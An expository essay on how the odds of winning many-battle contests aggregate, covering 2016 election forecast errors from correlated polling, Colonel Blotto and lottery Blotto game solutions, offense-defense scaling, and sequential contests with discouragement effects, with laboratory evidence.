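US presidential elections come close to a contest of fifty-odd battles. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to whoever wins there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538. In 2016 the forecasters who worked from polls all expected Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump, and according to Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, a review by the forecaster Drew Linzer, their best guesses gave her the same states and the same 323 electoral votes. Their confidence varied a great deal. FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71% chance, Linzer 88%, HuffPost 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. (Sources disagree about the New York Times. *Statistical Models and Uncertainty*, a set of course notes, puts its figure at 85%, while *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) has 91%.)

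Sam Wang's forecast at Princeton allowed for polling errors shared across states, so the popular explanation that the confident forecasters treated the states as independent doesn't quite fit it. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, Wang (2016) set out his method two days before the vote. He first combined 56 contests (the states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts) as if they were independent. He then calculated that all the polls would have to move 2.6 percentage points in the same direction to produce a tie, and estimated how large such a shared error was likely to be. This is the common-shock model, and Wang described it in those terms: independent errors cancel, correlated error remains, and only one parameter needs estimating.

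He set that parameter at less than a percentage point, whereas by his account FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. Wang's formula gives the shared error a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. Keeping his lead of 2.6 points and changing only the scale of the error produces almost the whole range of published forecasts:

| Scale of the shared polling error (points) | Clinton's chance of winning |
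|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 68% |

Wang himself gave the 95% figure as a more conservative alternative. He also considered a five-point error in the state polls, but saw no precedent for an error that large against the front-runner. Trump then beat Linzer's polling averages by an average of five points across the states. Nearly all the errors were in his favour, and he won five states, worth 90 electoral votes, where those averages had Clinton ahead.

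The morning after the election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had misjudged the correlated error by a factor of five and that this explained the gap between his 99% and the lower forecasts. His later account is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Before the 2020 election, he wrote for the Princeton Election Consortium that the shared error in 2016 was about two points and that allowing for it would have given Clinton a 68% chance. But that calculation starts from a lead of 1.1 points and a published probability of 93%, rather than 2.6 points and 98–99%. With the larger lead, a two-point error lowers the probability only to 86%.

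Natalie Jackson, who built the HuffPost forecast, thought the structure of her model was sound and blamed polls that were wrong in several key places. She conceded that Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, had been right that the errors could all go in one direction. Blaming the polls and blaming the model overlap here, because polls that are all wrong in the same way are a shared cause, and a model can allow for that possibility without knowing which way the error will go. Jackson had been reassured by how consistently the polls showed Clinton ahead in the states she needed, but polls with a common flaw would also agree with one another.

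The forecasts probably differed in more than their treatment of shared error. Linzer attributes FiveThirtyEight's lower figure to less trust in the polls, not to a more favourable reading of them for Trump. But Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) found that FiveThirtyEight's adjustments to the raw polls moved them towards Trump by about 1.5 points on average, which made Clinton's estimated lead smaller, apart from any extra uncertainty around it.

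Correlation between states can matter a great deal to a candidate who needs several upsets at once, as FiveThirtyEight's figures show. Chance's *Epic Fail?* reports that on election morning FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. His chance of winning all three would have been 0.8% if the states were independent and 16.5% if they were perfectly correlated. He won all three. FiveThirtyEight's simulations fell between these extremes because they included causes that states share. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (Volkening, Linder and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simulation that shifts the projected vote of Mormons a few points towards the Democrat, which changes the result in every state where many Mormons live.

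A forecast can include plenty of uncertainty and still get the correlation wrong. In FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast, Trump won the election in only 60% of the scenarios in which he carried California, a state so Democratic that winning it should have meant a national landslide. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) conjectures that the site had added large errors to each state independently. New evidence can be correlated too. The statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleague Kremp allowed for correlated state errors in their 2016 model, but when they updated it with early-voting tallies, they ignored the correlation among the tallies. *Election forecasting updating error* (2016) describes the result as illusory precision.

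The size of a shared shock is hard to estimate because each war or election provides only one observation of it. A forecaster can learn a lot from fifty states about how much states differ from one another, but the same national error affects all of them. Wang based his estimate partly on the last six presidential elections, in which the average error was 0.6 points. Six elections are too few to rule out an error several times larger.

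The 2016 shock was also an error in measuring the candidates' support, not luck on election day. Anyone predicting a war has the same problem. If the sides misjudge their relative strength, they misjudge it on every front, so the odds of victory can rise steeply with true strength but only gradually with the best available estimate, which is all a commander has when deciding whether to attack.

### Finding what could tip many battles at once

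Before using the independent formulas, it is worth listing whatever many battles depend on:

- A common weapon or component, which a single countermeasure could defeat everywhere.
- A common code base, where one flaw exposes every system that runs it. Copies of one AI model are a case of this.
- A supply line, if many fronts draw their fuel or ammunition from it.
- A commander or a doctrine, since one mistaken plan can send every unit to the wrong place.
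- A source of intelligence, including the estimate of the enemy's strength.

For each item, the analyst needs to estimate roughly how likely it is to fail and how the failure would change the side's chance of winning a typical battle. In a long war under the majority rule, a failure matters most if it pushes that chance below one half. A failure that cuts the chance from 60% to 52% leaves the side likely to win the war, while one that cuts it to 40% almost guarantees defeat.

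Suppose a side normally has a 60% chance of winning each battle. There is a 5% risk that the enemy has broken its codes and an independent 10% risk that its supply line fails, and either or both would cut its chance in every battle to 40%. The side keeps its advantage with probability $0.95 \times 0.90$, or 85.5%, and its overall chance of victory can't exceed that, however many battles it fights. Someone who averaged these cases into a single 57% chance per battle and treated the battles as independent would put its chance of winning a war of 1,001 battles at more than 99.99%.

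How long a failure lasts also matters. If the side notices the broken code after three defeats and changes it, those three battles share a cause but the other 998 don't, and the formulas for independent battles are nearly right again. But the side has no time to fix the flaw if the enemy can exploit it everywhere on the first day.

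## Letting each side choose how to spread its forces

In the formulas so far, a side has the same chance in every battle, but a commander can reinforce some fronts and leave others empty. Economists study this choice with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides secretly divide fixed forces over several fronts and the larger force takes each front. The odds on each front are therefore as steep as possible, with an infinite decisiveness exponent. In the standard version, all fronts are equally valuable, each side tries to take as many as it can, and troops left in reserve have no value.

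The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921 and solved it for two equal forces on three fronts. Gross and Wagner named it in a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force, where they also solved it for unequal forces on two fronts. According to Paarporn and Marden's survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, that solution remained the state of the art for over fifty years. In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces on three or more equally valuable fronts.

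### Why a predictable plan loses

Suppose each side has 12 units for three fronts, and one side always sends four to each. An opponent who expects this can send six to each of two fronts and none to the third, and win two fronts to one. Always sending six, six and none is no safer, because it loses the first and third fronts to an opponent who sends seven, four and one.

When the forces are equal, any fixed plan is vulnerable to an opponent who knows it. The opponent can abandon the front where the planner is strongest and use the troops it saves to slightly outnumber the planner on every other front. It then takes all the fronts but one, even if there are a hundred.

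A weaker side also gains a great deal from knowing how the stronger side will divide its troops. If the stronger side spreads its troops evenly over a hundred fronts, an opponent with half as many can slightly outnumber it on 49 fronts. Dividing them unevenly would not help the stronger side, because the most lightly held fronts would then take fewer troops to win. So a side with half the troops can take about half the fronts if it knows the other side's plan.

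Both sides therefore have to randomise, choosing a division by lot so that the opponent can't prepare for it.

### The weaker side's share of the fronts

Let $A$ be the stronger side's total force, $B$ the weaker side's, and $n$ the number of fronts. Roberson's solution, as Kovenock and Roberson present it, gives the weaker side an expected share of

$$\frac{B}{2A}$$

of the fronts whenever $B/A$ is greater than $2/n$. With five or more fronts, a side with half its opponent's forces can expect to take a quarter of them. Randomising has halved what the stronger side would lose if its plan were known.

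The formula follows from how the two sides randomise. The stronger side sends each front a random force between zero and $2A/n$, with every value equally likely, so the average is $A/n$. If the weaker side puts $x$ units on a front, it wins there with probability $nx/(2A)$. Each unit adds the same amount to its expected number of victories wherever it goes, so however the weaker side distributes a total force of $B$, it wins at most $nB/(2A)$ fronts on average.

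The weaker side leaves each front empty with probability $1 - B/A$ and otherwise draws a force from the same range as its opponent. It contests a front with probability $B/A$ and wins half of the fronts it contests, so its chance of winning a given front is again $B/(2A)$. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy. They call the stronger side's strategy "stochastic complete coverage" because every front gets some troops but the number is random.

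It is much harder to show that a side can draw all these random forces so that they always add up to its available total, but Roberson proved that it can. The General Lotto game avoids this difficulty by requiring each side to stay within its budget only on average. The share is then $B/(2A)$ for any number of fronts and any ratio of forces, and fronts can differ in value. Paarporn and Marden consider the Lotto game an accurate approximation to the Blotto game when there are about ten or more fronts.

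Some versions of the Blotto game still have no exact solution. When the two sides value the same fronts differently, nobody has shown in general that an equilibrium exists. In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019) offer a practical substitute in which each side draws random numbers for the fronts independently and rescales them to fit its budget. A side can gain little by departing from this strategy, and the possible gain becomes negligible as the number of fronts increases.

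The total is much more gradual than the individual fronts. Suppose that one front, chosen at random after the fighting, decides the whole war, so that a side's expected share of the fronts is also its chance of victory. The weaker side's odds then behave like a ratio form with an exponent of

$$\frac{1}{1 - B/(2A)}$$

This is 2 when the forces are equal and falls towards 1 as the weaker side becomes more heavily outnumbered. A side has a 10% chance of winning with one fifth of its opponent's forces and a 90% chance with five times as many, so the transition width is 25. Beyond ten fronts, adding more doesn't narrow it. If the stronger side knew how many troops it had to beat on a front, a tiny advantage there would be enough to win it, but the weaker side hides that number.

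When there are few fronts, a very weak side can expect to win a smaller share of them than $B/(2A)$. A side with 30% of its opponent's forces wins nothing on three fronts, because the stronger side can put a third of its troops on each, which is more than the weaker side's entire army. With seven fronts the formula applies, and the weaker side can expect to win 15% of them. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) lets both sides open new fronts before the fighting starts. Only the weaker side ever does so, and only if the gap in forces is above a threshold.

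Some investments, such as a new weapons system or a command centre, strengthen every front at once. Kovenock and Roberson analyse a game in which troops cost money and only one side can make such an investment. Suppose there are ten fronts worth 1 each, and the investment adds the equivalent of 0.5 in troops to every front for a total cost of 2. In equilibrium, that side buys it 80% of the time and expects a net gain of 3, while its opponent expects to gain nothing. The purchase is a shared cause, as described in the previous section, because whether the side buys affects its strength on all ten fronts together.

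### Aiming for a majority

Under the majority rule, a side's expected share of the fronts does not determine how often it wins. A side that takes a quarter of the fronts on average might take exactly a quarter in every war and always lose, or take all of them in one war out of four and none in the other three. The majority rule also changes what the sides aim for, since fronts beyond a bare majority are worth nothing, as are any fronts the losing side takes.

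Under this rule, twice the forces are enough to guarantee victory. Let $n$ be odd, and let side A have at least $2B$ units, which it divides evenly, so that every front gets at least $2B/n$. Side B needs $(n+1)/2$ fronts for a majority and must send more than $2B/n$ to each. In total that takes more than

$$\frac{n+1}{2} \times \frac{2B}{n} = B\,\frac{n+1}{n}$$

which is more than B has.

Side B loses even if it knows that side A will divide its forces evenly. With 101 fronts and half as many forces as side A, it could take at most 50 fronts, one short of a majority. An even division therefore guarantees victory to a side that has twice the forces and needs only a majority, though it is a poor plan for winning as many fronts as possible.

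The exact cut-off is slightly lower than 2. If ties go to the stronger side, an even division is safe once $A/B$ reaches $2n/(n+1)$, which is 1.5 for three fronts and 1.98 for 101. Below that ratio, no fixed plan is safe, because the $(n+1)/2$ most lightly held fronts have fewer than $B$ troops in total. The stronger side then has to randomise, and the weaker side has some chance of winning.

A side therefore has no chance of overall victory with half its opponent's forces and is certain to win with double. Going from no chance to certainty takes at most a fourfold increase in relative strength, or at most a 2.25-fold increase when there are three fronts. In the standard game, with the same fronts and troops, a side needs a 25-fold increase to go from winning a tenth of the fronts to winning nine tenths.

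How the chance rises within this range is mostly unknown. Paarporn and Marden's 2026 survey reports that researchers have found equilibrium strategies for the majority aim analytically only for three fronts. For larger numbers, Vu and colleagues cite an algorithm that approximates strategies with a guaranteed minimum result. The problem is hard because, under the majority aim, the value of winning one front depends on the results on all the others. A solution therefore has to specify the whole pattern of forces across the fronts, not only the range of forces on each.

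Unequal fronts complicate the problem further. In 1978, H. P. Young studied a version in which two lobbyists bribe voters who control different numbers of votes. A lobbyist wins by securing either the one large voter and any small voter, or all the small voters. In equilibrium, the lobbyists spend disproportionately on the large voter. If the large voter has two votes and three small voters have one each, the large voter holds 40% of the votes but half of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index.

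### Defending every front

For a side that must hold every front, Paarporn and Marden give a solution using the General Lotto game. A defender with force $X$ guards $n$ targets against an attacker with force $Y$, who needs to take only one. The attacker sends everything to one target chosen at random. The defender draws a random amount and puts the same amount on every target. The defender's chance of holding them all is

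$$\frac{X}{2nY} \quad \text{if } X < nY, \qquad 1 - \frac{nY}{2X} \quad \text{if } X \geq nY$$

This is exactly its share in an ordinary General Lotto game against an opponent with $n$ times as many troops. With 32 targets, the defender has a 10% chance at 6.4 times the attacker's strength, an even chance at 32 times and a 90% chance at 160 times. The width is 25 for any number of targets. The 32-step chain with $r = 1$ in every battle has a midpoint of 46 and a width of 23, so the odds under the must-win-all rule rise about as gradually in both cases, even though the two models treat a single battle differently.

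However, this result depends heavily on budgets holding only on average. An attacker in the General Lotto game can sometimes bring several times its usual force, as long as it brings less on other occasions. If $Y$ is instead a strict upper limit, a defender who has $32Y$ and wins ties can station $Y$ on every target and never lose, whereas the General Lotto game gives the same defender only an even chance. General Lotto is a good approximation for the expected number of fronts won but a poor one for an all-or-nothing aim, so an analyst has to ask whether the attacker can save up for one unusually large attack.

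### Fronts decided partly by luck

In most battles, the smaller force has some chance of winning. In the lottery Blotto game, each side still secretly divides a fixed force among the fronts, but its chance of winning each front is given by a smooth contest success function, usually the ratio form with $r = 1$.

The mathematician Lawrence Friedman solved this version in 1958 for sides that want to maximise the total value of the fronts they win. In his solution, each side divides its forces in proportion to the value of the fronts. If three fronts are worth 5, 3 and 2, both sides send them 50%, 30% and 20% of their troops. The ratio of forces is then the same on every front, and the weaker side wins each one with probability $B/(A+B)$. With half its opponent's forces, it can expect to win a third of the total value, compared with a quarter when the larger force on a front always wins it.

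Neither side needs to keep its plan secret here. A side that slightly outnumbers its opponent on a front is only slightly more likely to win there, so the weaker side can't exploit a known plan by abandoning some fronts.

The same is true for a majority of equal fronts. Take three fronts, $r = 1$, and a weaker side with half its opponent's strength. If both sides spread their forces evenly, the weaker side has a one-in-three chance on each front, and its chance of winning at least two is

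$$3 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \frac{2}{3} + \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{7}{27}$$

or about 26%. Suppose it gives up one front and puts half its troops on each of the other two, while the stronger side still covers all three evenly. It now has three quarters of its opponent's strength on each contested front, which gives it a $3/7$ chance there. But it must win both, and the chance of that is $9/49$, or about 18%. Concentrating improves its chance in each battle it fights but removes its margin for defeat.

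Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, prove a more general result for any exponent up to 1. Their proof starts with any uneven division and repeatedly averages the largest and smallest forces. Against an opponent who is spread evenly, averaging the forces on two fronts raises both the chance of winning at least one of them and the chance of winning both. A side that benefits from extra victories should therefore spread its forces evenly. In their model, more effort lowers a player's payoff, but averaging leaves total effort unchanged, so the argument also works when each side's total force is fixed.

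With equal fronts, independent luck and $r$ no greater than 1, each side's best reply to an even division of forces is to divide its own forces evenly. Even division by both sides is therefore an equilibrium, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same overall odds. So the binomial formulas, which use the same per-battle probability everywhere, still hold for a large class of contests in which both sides are free to move their troops.

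Concentrating forces can help when $r$ is above 1, because a small force then achieves very little, and adding troops to it brings increasing returns until it is closer to the enemy's size. The table shows the weaker side's chance of winning a majority of the same three fronts, again with half the enemy's strength, if the stronger side keeps its forces evenly spread.

| Decisiveness exponent $r$ | Weaker side covers all three fronts evenly | Weaker side covers only two fronts |
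|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 22% |
| 1 | 26% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 5.8% |

Covering only two of the three fronts becomes the weaker side's better plan once the exponent $r$ reaches about 1.65. At $r = 4$ it makes that side almost six times as likely to win, though its chance is still small. The gain also depends on surprise. If the stronger side knows which front its opponent has abandoned, it can leave a token force there and put nearly everything on the other two. At $r = 2$, this cuts the weaker side's chance from 13% to about 4%.

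Fronts may also differ in how much numbers matter. *Contests in two fronts*, by de Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues, models a war with one conventional front, where the exponent is above 1, and one guerrilla front, where it is below 1. A side that wins both fronts takes all the resources, and in one version of the game a split result leaves both sides with what they had. In the paper's example, the exponents are 5 and 0.5, and the poorer side has half its opponent's resources. Once the richer side puts more than about 58.5% of its resources into the conventional front, the poorer side does best by putting everything into the guerrilla front. It can then no longer win outright, but a stalemate is enough for it to survive. This outcome isn't stable, because the richer side would respond by moving nearly all its resources to the guerrilla front too.

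If sides can also choose how much to fight, the weaker one may decide that a majority isn't worth pursuing. Fan and colleagues look for equilibria in which both sides commit fixed, unrandomised efforts. Some of their prize rules treat both sides alike, so that the prize depends only on the number of battles won. For an odd number of battles $n$, they can guarantee a fixed-effort equilibrium under all of these even-handed rules, however unequal the sides' costs of effort, only if $r$ is at most $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for three battles and about 0.02 for 101. Above that limit, the majority rule has no such equilibrium once the costs are unequal enough, because the weaker side's small expected prize no longer justifies its effort. If the prize is instead proportional to the number of battles won, the equilibrium exists for any number of battles, provided $r$ is no more than 1. A steep victory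 rule can therefore discourage a weaker side from fighting at all, which makes its chance of winning lower than its available forces would suggest.

### Laboratory tests

It matters whether ordinary people play these games roughly as the theory predicts, because real commanders don't solve for equilibria. The theory makes very different predictions for the two versions. If the two sides have 200 and 120 units to spread over eight fronts, the weaker side in the Colonel Blotto game should on average leave 40% of the fronts empty and win 30% of all fronts. In the lottery version, it should send 15 units to every front and win 37.5% of them on average.

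In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) had people with unequal budgets play both versions. When the larger force on a front always won it, players with the smaller budget left some fronts empty and varied which ones, while players with the larger budget sent random but positive amounts to every front. In the lottery version, both players divided their resources equally among the fronts.

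The researchers became more cautious about how well their results supported the theory. The abstract of *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), their first version, claims support for all the major theoretical predictions. The later version claims support only for the main qualitative ones, and the published article (2013) also reports deviations from the theory. The experiment is good evidence that people switch between guerrilla tactics and even coverage when the rules of battle change, but weaker evidence for the exact formulas.

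Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, tested the case in which a small sample of the fronts decides the winner, so a player's expected share of the fronts becomes a probability of winning. The weaker player should give up on enough fronts to match the stronger player on the rest. In an experiment with 144 people, both weak and strong players took their relative strengths into account when allocating resources.

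People follow the equilibrium less closely when a front stands out. In *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests* (2021), Chowdhury, Kovenock and Rojo Arjona studied the lottery game with fronts that stood out because of their value or their label. Players sent more to these fronts than the equilibrium calls for, especially when the fronts stood out by value. When no front stood out, the results supported the equilibrium prediction.

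How much such a mistake lowers a side's chance of winning depends on the exponent. Suppose two equal sides fight over three fronts, and one sends half its troops to one front and a quarter to each of the others, while the other divides its troops evenly. With $r = 1$, the uneven side's chance of winning a majority falls only from 50% to 48%. If the larger force always wins, the same mistake loses two fronts and therefore the war. Assuming perfect allocation is therefore fairly safe when luck plays a large part in each battle, but much less safe otherwise.

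### When both sides grow

All these games keep the total forces fixed and ask how each side should divide them. Doubling both sides' forces changes none of the results, so relative strength seems to be all one needs to know about their resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, question whether real conflicts work this way by asking how an attacker's chance of success changes when both sides invest more.

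"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" examines simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growth in investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and studies it partly because some applications of AI in effect scale up existing capabilities.

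A small example shows how this can happen in the software case. Suppose a program has five flaws that neither side knows about at first. Both sides search independently and with equal effort $s$, and each finds any particular flaw with probability $1 - e^{-s}$. The defender repairs whatever it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. For each flaw, the probability of this is $(1 - e^{-s})e^{-s}$, so the attacker's overall chance is

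$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1 - e^{-s})e^{-s}\bigr)^5$$

At an effort of 0.1, nobody finds most of the flaws, and the attacker succeeds 36% of the time. At 0.7, each side finds about half of them, and the attacker's chance rises to 76%. At 3, both sides find almost all of them, and the attacker's chance falls to 22%.

Neither the ratio form nor the logistic form can reproduce this pattern, because the two sides' effort is equal at all three levels. With any fixed weights and exponent, the ratio form gives the attacker the same chance at each level, and the plain logistic form gives it 50%. The number of usable targets changes as both sides search, since extra effort first creates openings for the attacker and then closes them as the defender approaches complete coverage.

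The turning point depends partly on how many flaws there are and how quickly each side's search runs into diminishing returns. If the defender can't repair the flaws it finds, or new flaws appear as fast as old ones disappear, the defensive phase may never begin. To estimate the odds of such a contest, an analyst needs to know the absolute amount each side is investing as well as the ratio between them.

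## When battles come in sequence and the side behind fights less

In the previous section's games, each side commits its forces before it knows any results. In most wars, and in patent races and tennis matches, the battles come one after another and both sides can see who is ahead. The side that is behind may then fight less hard, which lowers its odds in the remaining battles. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it can occur even if the winner of a battle takes none of the loser's strength.

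Later work built on Harris and Vickers (1987), who modelled a race to a set number of victories and a tug-of-war, where the winner needs a set lead. In their tug-of-war, the leader spends more than the follower and is more likely to win the next battle. Klumpp and Polborn (2006) studied races in which luck affects each battle, and used the leader's advantage to explain why US presidential candidates care so much about New Hampshire, which votes early in the primaries. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-Battle Contests*, studied races in which each battle goes to the side that spends more on it.

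### A best-of-three contest solved backwards

Suppose two equally strong sides fight over a prize worth 100, and the first to win two battles takes it. Each battle follows the ratio form with $r = 1$, and neither side gets back what it spends. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, solve a version of this game by working backwards from the last battle.

A side's effort in any battle depends on its stake, which is the difference between what it can expect after winning the battle and what it can expect after losing it. If the stakes are $V$ and $W$, the equilibrium efforts are

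$$x = \frac{V^2 W}{(V+W)^2}, \qquad y = \frac{V W^2}{(V+W)^2}$$

Effort is proportional to the stake, so a side with three times its opponent's stake has odds of 3 to 1.

A third battle happens only if the score is level, and each side then has 100 at stake. Each side spends 25 and wins half the time, so its average net gain is 25.

In the second battle, the leader gets 100 if it wins and can expect 25 if it loses, so its stake is 75. The side behind gets nothing if it loses and can expect only 25 if it wins, because it must still fight a third battle. Its stake is therefore 25, a third of the leader's, so it spends 4.7 against the leader's 14.1 and has a 25% chance of levelling the score.

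In the first battle, the stakes are equal again. Each side can expect 67.2, net of later spending, if it wins and 1.6 if it loses, so each has a stake of 65.6 and spends 16.4.

The side behind fights less because catching up would only lead to another hard-fought battle at even odds. The winner of the first battle therefore wins the contest 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% if every battle were a coin toss.

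The effect is stronger when the bigger spender always wins. Two equal sides then spend so much on a deciding third battle that reaching it is worth nothing on average. The side behind therefore gains nothing on average by winning the second battle and gives up, so whoever wins the first battle wins the contest.

### How much steeper the odds become

Now suppose side A's effort counts for 1.22 times as much as side B's, so A has a 55% chance whenever both spend the same. Working backwards in the same way, A wins the first battle 61% of the time. It wins the second 81% of the time if it is ahead and 32% if it is behind, and it wins a third battle 55% of the time. Its overall chance is

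$$0.611 \times (0.808 + 0.192 \times 0.55) + 0.389 \times 0.317 \times 0.55 = 0.626$$

The binomial sum gives 0.575. The transition width falls from 17 to 5.3, which is about the width for a contest decided by a majority of nine battles at constant odds.

Most of the extra steepness comes from the first battle. If A's chance of winning it were still 55%, A's overall chance would be only 58%. Both sides know that an early lead will discourage whoever is behind, but A's stake in that lead is 28% larger, so A tries harder from the start.

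Early luck also matters more. If A loses the first battle, its chance of winning the contest drops to 17%, compared with 30% at constant odds. So if the weaker side wins the first battle, an observer should revise the forecast by more than the binomial formula implies.

The effect is much larger under the lead rule, even if a side needs a lead of only two.

| Victory rule | Overall chance of a 55% side, constant odds | Same side, costly effort | Width, constant odds | Width, costly effort |
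|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to win two battles | 57.5% | 62.6% | 17 | 5.3 |
| First to lead by two | 60% | 84% | 9 | 2.0 |

A best-of-three contest can be tied only once after it starts, but a tug-of-war can return to a tie many times. Each tie prolongs a draining fight, and the weaker side expects to gain little from continuing, so it gives up more readily than in a best-of-three.

### How large a lead is enough

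A long tug-of-war may be effectively decided well before either side has the lead it needs to win. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, prove that as a side's lead grows, its chance of overall victory approaches certainty, however large a lead the rules require. Their proof covers two equal sides whose effort reduces their own payoffs, for the ratio form with $r$ up to 1 and for similar formulas.

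For $r = 1$, their equations can be solved exactly for the odds in each battle. A side one battle ahead wins the next one 81% of the time, and a side two ahead wins it 98% of the time. The leader's chance of winning the contest is about 90.5% with a lead of one and 99.8% with a lead of two, whether victory requires a lead of 3 or 300. If every battle were even, a side two ahead in a contest requiring a lead of 100 would have a 51% chance of winning it.

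An analyst who put $m = 100$ into the lead-rule formula would therefore be describing a war that neither side would fight, because most of the battles would take place after the loser had stopped trying. Deng and colleagues also show that total spending stays well below the value of the prize, however large the required lead is. With $r = 1$, it is about 63% of the prize for any required lead of two or more.

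According to Deng and colleagues, this happens because the order of victories doesn't matter under either the majority rule or the lead rule. An early victory still counts after a hundred more battles, so a lead can build up.

Under some other rules, the side that is behind keeps fighting. If a side must win $K$ battles in a row, one defeat erases its run. For any given run of victories, the leader's chance of winning the contest falls towards 50% as $K$ grows, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Total spending also approaches that value in a long tug-of-war if random events sometimes reset the score to zero. So whether an early lead is decisive depends partly on whether a single reversal could erase it.

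### Fixed forces keep the odds constant

The discouragement effect depends on a side having a better use for the resources it doesn't spend. A firm can leave a patent race and invest elsewhere, but an army has little other use for its shells. A side that expects to be destroyed has no reason to save anything.

Klumpp (2021) studies this case in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, a University of Alberta working paper. Each side starts with a fixed budget, decides before each battle how much of the remainder to use, and gets no value from anything left over. In equilibrium, both sides use the same fraction of their remaining budgets in each battle. The ratio between those budgets and each side's chance of winning a battle therefore stay constant, as the lead-rule formula requires. With $r = 0.5$ and a required lead of six, a side with twice its opponent's budget has overall odds of $2^{0.5 \times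 6}$, or 8 to 1.

Effort still varies with the score. If the budgets are equal and the required lead is six, each side spends 2.8% of its remaining budget when the score is level and 9.1% when one side is a single victory from winning. If one side has five times the other's budget but the poorer side is about to win, both spend more than 38%. The odds stay the same because both sides raise their effort in the same proportion.

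Klumpp derives these strategies mathematically but relies on numerical checks, mainly for required leads from 2 to 10, to show that neither side can do better by deviating. The strategies pass only when $r$ is one half or less, which seriously limits the result. With $r = 1$ and a required lead of six, for example, a side that has half its opponent's remaining budget and is one victory from winning does better by spending all it has left on the next battle. The lead-rule examples with $r = 1$ therefore still need another reason to assume constant odds.

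Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019) found that when the side that wins a majority of battles wins the contest, sides with fixed budgets should divide what they have left evenly over the remaining battles, whatever the score. For the ratio form, this holds for $r$ up to 1, so the binomial formulas still apply. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2022), in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, show that Friedman's proportional division, from the simultaneous game, is also an equilibrium when battles come in sequence and players want to maximise the total value of the battles they win. With $r = 1$, the odds again stay constant.

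A heavy penalty for losing can reverse the discouragement effect if players care more about the near future than the distant future. Gelder showed in 2014 that the side behind may then make a "last stand", fighting harder than the leader to delay defeat. Without that impatience, delay would have no value, and the penalty would only add to what both sides were fighting over.

### Fresh fighters in every battle

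The odds can also stay constant when effort is a burden to the fighters, provided that different people fight each battle. In *Clausewitz on Auctions*, Häfner (2012) models war as a tug-of-war between two teams, each of which sends one randomly chosen member to each battle. Fighters on one side may be better equipped, so their effort counts for more. Neither fighter can observe how much the other values winning the war. The fighter who exerts more effort, after adjusting for equipment, wins the battle, so the only uncertainty is how motivated the opponent is.

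A fighter cares about how much this battle changes the team's chance of winning the war. Any change that helps one team hurts the other by the same amount, so both fighters have the same probability at stake. When the stakes rise, both increase their effort in proportion, and the odds of the battle don't change.

If valuations on each side are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the odds in one battle equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths, where a side's strength is its equipment quality multiplied by its maximum valuation. The lead-rule formula then gives the odds in the war. Häfner derives the ratio form from how people choose to fight instead of assuming it.

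*A Tug of War Team Contest* (Häfner 2015) explains why both sides fight hardest when the stronger team is close to defeat. When the stronger team is close to victory, the member fighting for it has little reason to try, because later teammates will probably make up for a loss. The opponent also has little reason to try, because weaker teammates would probably waste a win. Both reasons are weaker when the stronger team is about to lose the war. If the stronger team wins 60% of battles and a team needs a three-battle lead to win the war, effort on both sides is about five times as high when the stronger team is one defeat from losing as when it is one victory from winning.

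Häfner's result is compatible with the discouragement effect found in contests between two individuals. Each fighter in the model takes part in only one battle, so the model leaves out the prospect of later effort that makes an individual give up. It fits a long war with changing troops better than a contest in which one decision-maker on each side must supply the effort for every battle.

### Do people who fall behind give up?

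Mago and colleagues tested the best-of-three game on 108 students at Chapman University. Each student played 20 contests for a prize of 100 units, each against a new randomly chosen opponent. The results below are from the version with $r = 1$ and no reward for winning individual battles.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort in the second battle | 14.1 | 37.0 |
| Effort of the player behind | 4.7 | 28.1 |
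| Contests over after two battles | 75% | 61% |
| Total effort per player | 32 | 60.8 |

Players who fell behind spent less than the leaders, as predicted, but they spent more in the second battle than in the first, although the prediction was that they would cut back sharply. If the third battle was even, the winner of the first won about 80% of contests. That is less than halfway from the 75% expected if every battle were a coin toss to the predicted 87.5%, so a calculation that assumes full discouragement would make the odds too steep for these players.

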